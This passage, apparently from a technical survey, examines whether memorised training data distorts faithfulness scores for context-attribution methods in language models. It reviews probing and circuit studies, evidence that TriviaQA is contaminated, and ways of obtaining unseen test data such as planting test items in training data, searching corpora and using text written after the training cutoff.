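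The poor source separation is also weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Trinh and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context and the base model did not, so no segment is needed to answer them correctly. The labels record which collection each segment came from, not what produced the answer. A method that correctly found that none of the six segments mattered would label them all as in-weights knowledge and score exactly 0.5, because three of them are.

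### Did faithfulness scores rise?

The study does not answer this question, although it comes close. Trinh and colleagues report the top-k drop and LDS only for five other datasets, including HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail, and do not compare scores from before and after fine-tuning. ContextCite had the highest LDS on all five, between 0.77 and 0.97, partly because it fits its scores to random removals, which LDS also uses. These results compare the methods but do not show how memorisation affects any of them.

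The study reports top-k utility and removal impact only for the base model. Measuring them on the fine-tuned model as well would have shown whether the same explanation method scores better once the model has learned the material.

AttriBoT's scores do hint at the direction. AttriBoT scores a segment by how much the answer's log-probability falls when that segment is removed, so the score of its highest-ranked segment is the top-1 drop. If the highest scores fell along with the others, the top-1 drop fell too, and memorisation made the explanations look worse on this measure, as the theory predicts for context-independent recall. But Trinh and colleagues show only the distribution of scores over all segments, so the highest ones may not have fallen.

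The same reasoning may explain what happened to TokenShapley. Its attribution scores hardly changed, so it continued to give high scores to segments whose removal probably mattered less after fine-tuning. This would lower its top-k drop even if its explanations stayed the same. The effect of memorisation on a faithfulness score therefore depends on how the attribution method works and on what the model knows.

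### A small denominator

Both utility and removal impact divide by the full-context gain, which Trinh and colleagues do not report. The gain appears to have been very small for Llama. For three of the four methods, every value of both metrics is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding, as would happen if the full context raised the number of correct answers by eight. A single question would then change a method's score by 0.125. If the study used all 1,987 questions, eight more correct answers would be a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

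This reading fits an odd result for TracLLM on Llama, where removing the top segment had an impact of 0.75 but removing the top two had an impact of only 0.38. Removing more evidence would normally do more damage. The gain was eight questions, so the two results differ by three questions.

The values for Qwen3 8B are all consistent with a gain of 43 questions, so they are probably steadier. Even so, comparisons between methods on this benchmark deserve little weight. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of nine comparisons, but three of those nine are for Llama.

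A small gain would also be a problem for the design, because the base model is supposed to lack the knowledge and get it from the context. If the context hardly improved Llama's accuracy, the model either already knew many of the answers or couldn't use the passages. Trinh and colleagues kept the "unseen" documents out of the fine-tuning, but these may still have been in the models' original training data, which is not public.

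### Why relevant passages get low scores

Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure. They point out that ContextCite can give a supporting passage a low score, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already noticed. But ContextCite is meant to find the sources that caused a statement (contributive attribution), not the sources that support it (corroborative attribution).

However, a low score does not show that the model answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two other causes, repetition among the sources and an earlier part of the answer that carries the same information. Suppose a model reads about someone born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source may get no credit for the age, because masking the source leaves the model's first sentence in place, and the model can calculate the age from that.

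Repetition is a particular risk in WMDP-Cyber++, because GPT-4o selected all six segments for their relevance to the same question. Repetition could explain why some relevant segments had low scores from the start, but not why scores fell after fine-tuning, since the segments did not change.

### Reading an answer the model already knows

People who argue that memorisation inflates faithfulness scores often describe a model that doesn't use its context because it has memorised the answer. Masking alone can't establish whether this is what happens internally.

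Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to detect whether a model had recalled an answer or read it in a passage. Their probe was a small classifier that took the model's internal vectors as input. They needed training answers whose source was certain, so they took named people, places and organisations from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could name each one without its passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to recall it. If it failed all three tests, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. Each passage ended with a cue for the model to supply the name.

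They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A linear probe that used the vectors from all layers at the first generated token had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight) of 0.91 to 0.92 on passages from new articles. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probe's success.

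An earlier study, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), uses prompts that contradict what the model learned, so the model's answer shows whether it followed the prompt or its learned knowledge. Brink and colleagues argue that this confuses where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a conflict. Although they had not trained their own probe on conflicts, it did better on the conflict-based test, scoring 0.77 on Llama compared with 0.64 for the earlier probe.

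They then applied the probe to SQuAD questions that the models could answer correctly without the passage. The same situation arises in a benchmark that a model has partly memorised, where memory and passage agree and either is enough to answer the question. When the models were also given the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage.

This figure depends on the probe's accuracy, which Brink and colleagues tested in two ways. When they paired known questions with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it does not simply detect that a passage is present. When they inserted the correct answer into an unrelated passage, its accuracy on Llama fell to 72.4%. The probe can therefore misclassify an answer when the answer's words appear in the context, as they always did in the 87.1% experiment.

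The observed share of 87.1% can be roughly corrected for the probe's errors. If the probe performs as it did for Llama on ordinary SQuAD questions, it wrongly assigns 27.6% of memory-based answers to the context when the passage contains the answer, and correctly identifies 97.7% of context-based answers. The true share is then about 85%. The error rate could be higher in a relevant passage than in an unrelated one, but it would have to be much higher to reverse the result.

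The finding weakens the case for assuming that a model ignores the passage when it has memorised the answer. But it doesn't show that the usual faithfulness scores are reliable. The models could answer all of these questions without the passage, so they can still answer from memory when a researcher masks it.

A removal-based method would then give the passage little credit, although the probe identifies it as the source of the answer. The two results are compatible because the probe estimates what the model did with the full input, while masking measures what it would have done with less. Even an explanation that names the sentence the model used would therefore get a poor comprehensiveness score.

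### Different components for reading and recall

If reading and recall use different parts of a model, a researcher could check directly for a switch between them. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the circuits for each. They had a larger model write a passage for each of 1,000 factual questions. One version of the passage gave a false but plausible answer, such as New York instead of Seattle for the location of the Space Needle. The other had a dash in place of the answer, so the model being tested had to answer from memory.

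The researchers looked for the important components in Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 by replacing a component's output with its output from a run on an altered question and passage. If the probability of the original answer fell sharply, the component was important.

When the models answered from the passage, about ten attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Recall involved more than 30 heads and relied more on the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately. The researchers could also make a model switch from memory to the passage. Strengthening the attention to the answer's position in the passage did this in 92% of the cases in which the model had answered from memory, and disabling the main feed-forward layers for recall did so in 68%.

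The two circuits are less separate than these results suggest. Six of the 14 heads that Basu and colleagues list for reading in Llama are also among the 83 they list for recall, though they describe the overlap as low. Llama has 1,024 heads, so only about one would overlap by chance. Some heads probably pass on an answer whether the model read it or recalled it.

Basu and colleagues found that a single attention head usually pointed to the answer in the passage, and they built an attribution method from it. When the model answered from memory, the head still pointed to where the answer should have been, although only a dash was there. An explanation based on that head would select a short, plausible piece of text that did not supply the answer. It could pass a sufficiency test, because the model recalls the answer when shown the rest of the sentence containing the dash, but it should fail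 a comprehensiveness test.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use all the attention heads rather than one, weighting them so that the heads together predict the effect of removing text. This should reduce the credit given to a passage that the model attends to but does not need. The method also cannot identify a passage that the model read but did not need, because removing that passage has no effect to learn from.

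In a benchmark, the passage usually agrees with what the model remembers. Neither version of the passage in the circuit study does, which limits what the study shows about memorised benchmarks. One version has a dash where the answer would be, so the model can fill the gap from memory without contradicting the passage. The other version conflicts with the model's memory, but its instructions tell the model to follow the passage.

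### Which memories override the passage

Brink and colleagues studied three models of similar size, so their 87.1% may not hold for other models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a model rely on memorised knowledge or on its context in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Then they showed each model a biography with altered facts and recorded whether it gave the memorised answer or the altered one.

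The structure of the training documents made a large difference:

- When each document stated a fact only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context.
- When documents repeated the facts in different words, the models learned both skills, but followed the context even if they were confident of the memorised answer.
- When 1% of the facts in the opening paragraphs were wrong, the models gradually shifted towards memory. They also became worse at reading about people they had never seen, with a final accuracy of 31.5%.
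- When some people also appeared far more often than others, as on the web, that accuracy was 84.0%.

Under this last, most realistic condition, the models gave the memorised answer for the most frequent 5% of people and the answer in the context for the rarest 5%. They followed the context even for some rare facts that they could recall. Whether a model overrode its context therefore depended on how confident it was, not just on whether it had memorised the fact.

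Kim and colleagues also found that attention changed during training in the models that lost their reading skill. Early on, these models attended mostly to the context. Later they attended more to the person's name, even when that person had not appeared in training. If a benchmark question contains the name and is left unmasked, recall that depends on the name will seem independent of the context.

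Conflict tests on full-size models show how much later training matters. Kim and colleagues compared two open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests:

| Model | Gave the memorised answer, before → after | Gave the answer in the context, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 87% → 18% | 5% → 78% |
| OLMo 7B | 55% → 21% | 39% → 72% |

Attribution studies mostly use instruction-tuned models, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did when they tested ContextCite. These models probably use the passage even when they have memorised the answer. However, Kim and colleagues measured only cases where the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and a model that follows the passage in those cases can still answer from memory when the passage is masked.

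### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

These results also affect how to interpret the WMDP-Cyber++ experiment. Kim and colleagues took one of their small models that almost always followed the context and trained it for another 500 steps on data about 1,000 people, with some errors in the context. It began to give memorised answers more often, especially where it was confident. A little training can therefore change how much a model relies on memory rather than context, as well as what knowledge it holds. Either change could have caused the fall in scores that Trinh and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

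The format of the training data may matter too. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given and less on stored knowledge. Fine-tuning on examples without such text might make a model rely less on the text it is given, even on topics that the training did not cover. That would lower the scores of all six segments in WMDP-Cyber++, including the three from the other collection, which is what the results seem to show.

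It is also unclear what the models learned. An accuracy of 96.8% is surprisingly high for a model that has only read background documents. In defining source separation, Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training set. If the fine-tuning included them, the models learned to link questions directly to answers, and the study tested contamination with test items instead of knowledge of the passages. Such training would favour recall triggered by the question, which lowers comprehensiveness. The study would then provide little evidence about recall triggered by a cue in the passage, which is the only kind that should raise every score.

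The new knowledge may even be stored in a different part of the model from knowledge learned in pretraining. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They added these weights to both the attention and feed-forward layers in Qwen3, but only to the attention layers in Llama. Basu and colleagues found that recall of facts from pretraining relied heavily on the feed-forward layers. Recalling a fact learned from a few passes over a small collection may also require more specific cues than recalling one that appeared in thousands of differently worded pages. Planting the test material in the pretraining data, as the Hubble project did, would avoid most of these problems, but nobody has yet tested attribution methods on such models.

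## Whether TriviaQA is absent from pretraining data

Planting test material in a model's pretraining data is expensive. A cheaper approach is to keep an existing model and find a dataset that it has never seen. One candidate is TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions with supporting documents. The argument for using it as a control runs as follows:

1. An attribution method scores well on benchmarks that the model has probably seen.
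2. TriviaQA is absent from the model's pretraining data.
3. The method scores equally well on TriviaQA.
4. Memorisation therefore did not produce the earlier scores.

No published work seems to make this argument. *FaithLM* (2024) tests explanations on 300 TriviaQA questions with long documents, but it presents them as a reading-comprehension task, not as unseen data. It also grades a different kind of explanation, written in ordinary sentences. A second model writes the opposite of the explanation, and the score is how often the tested model changes its answer when the prompt includes this false statement. In one example, a model explains an answer about magnets by saying that similar poles repel. It reverses its answer when the prompt states that similar poles attract, which raises the explanation's score. The test masks nothing, and a model that sticks to a memorised answer would lower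 the score, so the results have little bearing on sufficiency or R².

The argument is still worth answering, because a dataset that existing models had not seen would be very useful. The argument's second step combines three claims, about the text of the questions, the facts that answer them and the documents that come with them.

### How TriviaQA was made

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA from question-answer pairs on 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. To find documents, they entered each question, without its answer, into Bing and downloaded the top ten results. They also used a program to identify the people, places and things in the question, and added the Wikipedia pages about them. They then discarded every document that did not contain the answer, which left 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents averaging 2,895 words. One question asks which 1961 commando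 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. Its document describes the campaign and mentions the answer, *The Guns of Navarone*.

This procedure keeps TriviaQA's questions separate from its documents, but it does not prevent either from entering pretraining data. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions without looking at the documents, and Joshi and colleagues removed their 14 trivia sites from the search results, along with any page whose address contained "trivia", "question" or "answer". A company could still download the trivia sites themselves later to train a language model. Requiring each document to contain the answer also makes the facts less likely to be new to a model, because it limits TriviaQA to questions whose answers already appeared on a relevant public page by 2017.

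### Matching the text of the questions

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) from the test items. Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this in *GLaM* for a Google model with a training corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens. They counted an item as overlapping if any of its n-grams appeared in the corpus, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the dataset.

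| Dataset | Text supplied with the question | Overlapping items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 141 of 3,610 | 3.9% |
| TriviaQA | None | 2,121 of 11,313 | 18.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Passage | 11,234 of 11,873 | 94.6% |
| DROP | Passage | 9,361 of 9,536 | 98.2% |
| QuAC | Passage | 7,353 of 7,354 | over 99.9% |

This is the best evidence that TriviaQA is unseen, since more than four-fifths of its items had no match. However, Du and colleagues gave the model TriviaQA's questions without the documents, so their count almost certainly excluded them. An attribution study would include the documents, because they are the text it masks.

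The count is also unreliable for the questions themselves. The average TriviaQA question has 14 words, so it contains seven runs of eight words, all of which include the seventh and eighth words. Changing either of these two words therefore hides the match, even if the other 13 words are identical. The search also misses paraphrases. Stock phrases cause the opposite error, a false match. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "is to the left of the red ball", a template phrase from another benchmark.

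Singh and colleagues compared four ways of counting overlap on 13 benchmarks. They searched the training data of the first Llama models and the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained. They judged each method by whether the items it flagged seemed to have helped the model:

estimated performance gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on items marked as clean

On TriviaQA, this gain was statistically significant for all seven models with two of the counting methods, and for at least five with the others. Singh and colleagues list TriviaQA among the benchmarks with substantial contamination in both corpora. They found that searching only for runs of more than eight matching tokens missed many items that appeared to have helped the models. This may be why Meta reported no effect on TriviaQA when it checked Llama 2 using runs of at least ten tokens.

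The accuracy gain is only a correlation, since a question that appears word for word on the web may be about a well-known fact that the model could have learned from other pages. But the presence of the questions matters more for the control than their effect on accuracy. If many of them are in the training data, the model has seen at least part of the supposedly unseen dataset.

These results cover models from 2023 and earlier. Outsiders can't run the same search when a model's training data is undisclosed, as with the Llama 3 models in the attribution studies. The developers may have removed some of the questions from that data, but Singh and colleagues note that such filtering is never perfect.

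### Counting documents about the facts

Even if a developer removed every quiz question, the model could learn the answers from other pages. The larger Llama models gained less from contaminated TriviaQA questions than the smaller ones did. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger models also did well on the clean questions, which left less room for improvement.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often the facts themselves occur in training data. They used a program that recognises which person, place or thing a piece of text refers to, and ran it on five corpora totalling 2.1 terabytes. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its main subject and its answer. For a question about which city Dante was born in, they would count the documents that mention both Dante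 and Florence.

A document can mention both a question's main entity and its answer without answering the question. Kandpal and colleagues checked one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. At that rate, a question with 1,000 such documents would have about 330 that answer it. Most TriviaQA questions had between 100 and 100,000 such documents in the Pile.

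Models answered questions more accurately when the pretraining data contained more relevant documents. Accuracy for BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. Human results on Natural Questions suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could see the necessary background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

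Kandpal and colleagues also tested for causation by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and removed all the documents counted for those questions, about 30% of the training corpus. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many documents. There was little difference on questions with few documents, because both models did poorly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

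This experiment removes a fact from all the pages at once, as a test of in-weights knowledge should, but Kandpal and colleagues measured only accuracy. Comparing the faithfulness scores of explanation methods on the two models would have come close to showing whether memorisation inflates those scores.

Their counts can't be used to find TriviaQA questions whose facts are absent from the pretraining data. They discarded questions with no matching documents, assuming the program had failed to recognise the subject or the answer. Switching to a model with different training data is unlikely to help either. Counts in different corpora had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that are common in one corpus are usually common in the others.

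### The supporting documents

TriviaQA's documents are Wikipedia pages and web pages that ranked highly in a search engine. Developers commonly train language models on both. GLaM's training data, for example, included Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. There seems to be no published count of the TriviaQA documents in any particular corpus.

The overlap rates of 95% or more for SQuAD, DROP and QuAC suggest that the share is high, because their passages also come from Wikipedia or other public text. But the matching rule that misses altered questions also exaggerates the overlap of long passages. A document of 2,895 words contains 2,888 runs of eight words, and a single match flags it. A web page that quotes one sentence from the document would therefore be enough to flag it, even if the rest of the document was not in the training data.

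The shared source is a problem for the control even without an exact count. HotpotQA's passages also come from Wikipedia, so comparing its scores with those on TriviaQA's Wikipedia documents would compare two sets of text that were probably both in the model's pretraining data.

### Repeated questions within TriviaQA

A model can also encounter paraphrases of TriviaQA's test questions in the dataset's training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 71.7% of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set. They examined 1,000 test questions by hand and found that 33.6% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer. In a sample of 100 such pairs from the datasets they studied, 81 differed by only one or two words.

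They trained a version of BART on TriviaQA's training questions and tested it without any documents:

| Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question repeats a training question | 67.3% |
| Only the answer appears in the training set | 16.3% |
| The answer does not appear in the training set | 0.8% |

BART answered 26.7% of all the questions correctly. A simpler program, which found the most similar training question and returned its answer, got 28.9%.

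These repetitions affect any model trained on TriviaQA's training set, even if its developer excluded the test set. The training set can enter through instruction tuning, because developers often reuse existing question-answering datasets for it. Google's FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, had TriviaQA among its tasks. Attribution studies mostly use instruction-tuned models, so a third of the test questions could be close copies of questions the model was trained on.

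### Answering without the documents

The most direct check is to give a model the questions without the documents. Du and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly with 64 example questions in its prompt, and GLaM 75.0% with one. These models date from 2020 and 2021, and today's leading models are far more capable.

Joshi and colleagues asked a person to answer some of the questions using the documents. The person correctly answered 79.6% of those with Wikipedia documents, less than five percentage points above GLaM's score without documents. The figures come from different samples, and the person had to skip any question that the document did not fully answer. Even so, they show that a model may have little need for the documents.

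In *Entities as Experts*, Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020) trained a small model on Wikipedia and then on TriviaQA's training questions. The model answered 43.2% of the test questions without documents. Lucky guesses can't account for this, because TriviaQA has 40,478 different answers. Repeated questions explain only part of it, because a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question scored 28.9%. The model was much less accurate on answers that appeared fewer than 100 times in its Wikipedia text, as would be expected if it had learned many of the facts there.

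Researchers, including Du and colleagues, Kandpal and colleagues, and Févry and colleagues, regularly use TriviaQA without its documents to measure how much knowledge a model has stored. The control would require the model to have no stored knowledge about those same questions.

### For which models is TriviaQA held out?

The answer depends on whether the question text, the facts or the supporting documents must be unseen. The question text could be new to a model whose developer removed the questions and their paraphrases from all stages of training, although an outsider would find this hard to verify. The facts are unlikely to be new to any general-purpose model trained on Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. The closest exception is Kandpal and colleagues' second model, and only for the questions whose documents they removed. The supporting documents would be new only to a model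 whose training data excluded those pages and any copies of them.

Small models may have seen the facts in TriviaQA during pretraining without memorising them. On questions with a count of more than 100,000 relevant pretraining documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters. A researcher could use the small model to obtain explanations for facts it has not memorised. But the small model is probably also worse at reading, so a difference in explanation scores between the two models could come from either memorisation or reading ability.

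### What an equal score would show

An attribution method could get the same sufficiency score on TriviaQA as on an older benchmark even if memorisation had improved both scores. In the illustrative example used earlier, the sufficiency loss was 0.01 for a memorised item and 0.17 for an unseen one. If three-quarters of the items in each dataset were memorised, the average loss would be 0.05 on both, instead of 0.17 without memorisation. TriviaQA would work as a control only if it contained far fewer memorised items than the older benchmark, and the evidence gives no reason to expect that.

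Even if every TriviaQA item were unseen, equal scores on TriviaQA and the older benchmark could hide an effect of memorisation. Comprehensiveness was 0.65 for the unseen item, 0.02 for context-independent recall and 0.85 for recall from a single cue. If a quarter of the older benchmark's items involved context-independent recall and the rest recall from a single cue, their average would be 0.64, almost the same as for unseen items, although memorisation had changed every item's score. Reporting several scores together with the no-context baseline would make such a coincidence easier to spot.

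TriviaQA also mixes reading with stored knowledge by design. Joshi and colleagues found that 17% of the examples they analysed required knowledge from outside the document. One question asks for the female member of the pop duo Eurythmics. The document names Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart, but the reader has to know which is a woman. In other cases, the document contains the answer but not the facts that connect it to the question. A model might still choose the right name because it recognises that name as the answer. Masking the name could then sharply lower the answer's probability, and the explanation would get a good comprehensiveness score even though the model relied on cue-triggered recall.

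The attention head that Basu and colleagues used for attribution selects a plausible passage even when the model answers from memory. So if explanations were equally plausible on TriviaQA and another benchmark, that would not show that the model used the documents either.

An equal score on TriviaQA would still show that the method's results are not limited to the format of one benchmark, since TriviaQA has quiz questions and long documents. If word-for-word copies of the test questions are rarer for TriviaQA than for the other benchmark, an equal score would also be weak evidence that such copies do not raise the scores. It would not rule out the possibility that memorised facts raise both scores.

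A lower score on TriviaQA would be just as hard to interpret. Its documents are long, and the R² of SPEX generally fell as inputs got longer. Some documents may also state the answer several times, which can lower comprehensiveness. The score could therefore be lower even if the model had memorised both datasets or neither of them.

A model that fails to answer a TriviaQA question without the documents could still recall the answer when it sees a name in one of them, so keeping only the questions it fails would not rule out memorisation. Better controls would change the facts or use models with known differences in training data. *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* (2023) changes the facts by generating documents that contradict TriviaQA's answers, and *Hubble* provides models with known differences in training data.

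## Ways to obtain data a model has not seen

A model has probably seen a well-known dataset such as TriviaQA, so researchers need other ways to obtain unseen data. They can control what goes into the training data, search it afterwards, use text written after training, make up facts, or infer from the model's probabilities what it has seen. These methods differ in whether the wording, the fact or the source document is new to the model.

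### Planting test items in the training data

The strongest control is to train a model on data that contains some test items and not others, with chance deciding which. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted questions with their correct answers at random points in a collection of educational web pages. Some questions appeared between 4 and 144 times, and 10,000 did not appear at all. The models then answered all the questions:

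| Model size | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended under a well-known scaling law. Developers now use far more data, and Bordt and colleagues found that additional fresh text makes a model forget planted questions. With twice the recommended amount, the smallest model scored 18 percentage points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on unseen ones. With 15 times the amount, there was no clear difference. They also tried planting questions only early in training. After further training on five times the recommended amount, even 144 copies of a question no longer raised accuracy.

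Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the recommended amount of data. It was one of ten experiments in a single training run. Four copies of a question, spread over the whole run, raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. When they inserted the questions early in the run, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after as much further training as in the earlier study, so the effect of heavy repetition may last.

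In that test, the effect of four copies also remained significant, but the effects of the intermediate numbers of copies did not. Forgetting can't explain this pattern, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. The two models they compare are suitable because both started from the same random weights and saw the same data in the same order, apart from the experimental changes.

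In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in training data and trained a separate model for each number of copies. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters and had to write out a solution instead of choosing an answer. Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. It fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had been reciting. However, the uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems, and a more capable model might learn something general from the same text.

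Even one copy made the reference solutions more probable. For most of the models, the improvement was larger than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated unlimited computing power could achieve on clean data. Their estimate extrapolates from very small models, but the direction of the effect matters here because faithfulness scores mostly track probability. A planted item could therefore change an explanation's score even with too few copies to affect accuracy.

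Later training can also weaken a planted memory. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, which are separate from its test set. This made the test solutions more probable for models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and less probable for those trained on more than 10. Researchers would have to check that an instruction-tuned model still retains the planted memory before testing explanations on it.

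*Hubble* provides public models with one or eight billion parameters, so researchers don't have to train their own. Its planted texts appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To make these counts accurate, the team first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts from the rest of the data. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

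The format of the planted text also matters. The Hubble team planted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of what a missing word refers to, in multiple-choice form, then tested the model with fill-in-the-blank versions. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. A researcher who plants questions in one format and computes explanations in another might conclude that memorisation has no effect when the model did not recall the planted text.

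The items left out must also have no near-duplicates in the training data. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the common benchmarks they examined. For example, the answer to a science question about why a toy boat moves towards the shore is that waves transfer energy, and a question in another benchmark is about what a wave transfers. If a researcher adds one to the training data and uses the other as an unseen control, the model has seen the answer to both. When Bordt and colleagues checked the questions left out after removing such pairs, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on them and a clean model scored 41.9%.

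If the planted items are about the real world, a model may also have learned the answers from other pages, so the comparison shows only the effect of the extra copies. These studies all measured accuracy or the probability of the correct text, not the quality of explanations.

### Searching an open corpus

If a developer publishes a model's training data, a researcher can search it for the test items. Scanning terabytes of text for every query would take too long, so search tools build an index first. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Compression reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile,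 and can count a phrase's occurrences within seconds.

To test a benchmark item, they cut it into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and calculate the share that occur in the corpus. They call an item clean if the share is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%. For reading-comprehension datasets they check the passage, and found contamination of up to 40% in SQuAD. Du and colleagues' figure was much higher, but they searched a different corpus and counted an item as contaminated if a single run of words matched. Neither figure shows whether the matching text included the sentence with the answer.

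Singh and colleagues found that counting only the longest match in an item works better than adding up all the matches, which may come from unrelated pages. They also found that ignoring phrases that are rare in the corpus misses contamination, since even one occurrence can matter.

Exact search cannot find reworded passages. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search program that allows for substituted, inserted and missing words. The program represents words with similar meanings as similar vectors. It builds variants of the query one word at a time and drops each variant as soon as it has no match in the corpus. This keeps the number of variants small enough to search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. The program found benchmark contamination that exact search had missed.

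However, similar phrases can refer to different facts. The program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62 out of a maximum of 1. A match like this could lead a researcher to discard a question about an Olympic champion because the corpus mentions who came third.

Some training texts have the same content as a test item but almost none of its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these "semantic duplicates" in 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and in all of its later training data. They turned each text into a vector, retrieved the texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether learning from a text would be enough to solve the item. In two programming benchmarks, they found duplicates for 75.9% of CodeForces problems and all MBPP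 problems. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Even this search is incomplete. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels, they found that it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text covered only part of the test problem or the test problem covered only part of the training text. Failing to find a match therefore does not prove that the content was absent, although a match can prove that the model had access to it. For a factual question, any page that states the fact is equivalent to a semantic duplicate, and Kandpal and colleagues found thousands of relevant pages for many TriviaQA questions.

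Searching only the pretraining data can miss test items that a model saw later in training. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in data from Olmo 3's last training stage. The developers had tried to filter out test items and have since corrected the error.

A further difficulty is that training on some of a benchmark's questions may improve a model's accuracy on the others. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it had not seen. Bordt and colleagues found no such gain on unseen questions when they planted questions in pretraining data. One likely reason for the difference is that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on worked solutions by a stronger model, which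 could teach a method as well as an answer.

A model can sometimes complete a text even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as part of the training data if the data contains a run of n tokens from it, and examines cases where a model completes texts that do not meet this definition. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated one of its experiments. They chose 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens that a model could recite, removed all exact copies from the data, and trained the model again. It still completed 74.4% of them. Many were software licences and other standard notices, which exist online in many slightly different versions, so the result is less worrying for an ordinary news story than for a much-copied encyclopedia article.

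### Text from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on text written after its developer finished collecting data. Researchers therefore need only a reliable cutoff date to find unseen text, even when the training data is secret. The Hubble team, for example, took passages from Wikipedia articles about events after the cutoff of its web corpus. The standard models have not seen these passages, but the matching models trained on planted copies of some of them.

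A model's release date is a poor substitute for its training data cutoff. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao et al., 2025) uses AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, as unseen data for four models. The competition took place in February 2025, and one of the models, Qwen3 8B, came out that April. Going by the dates alone, its developer could have included the problems late in training.

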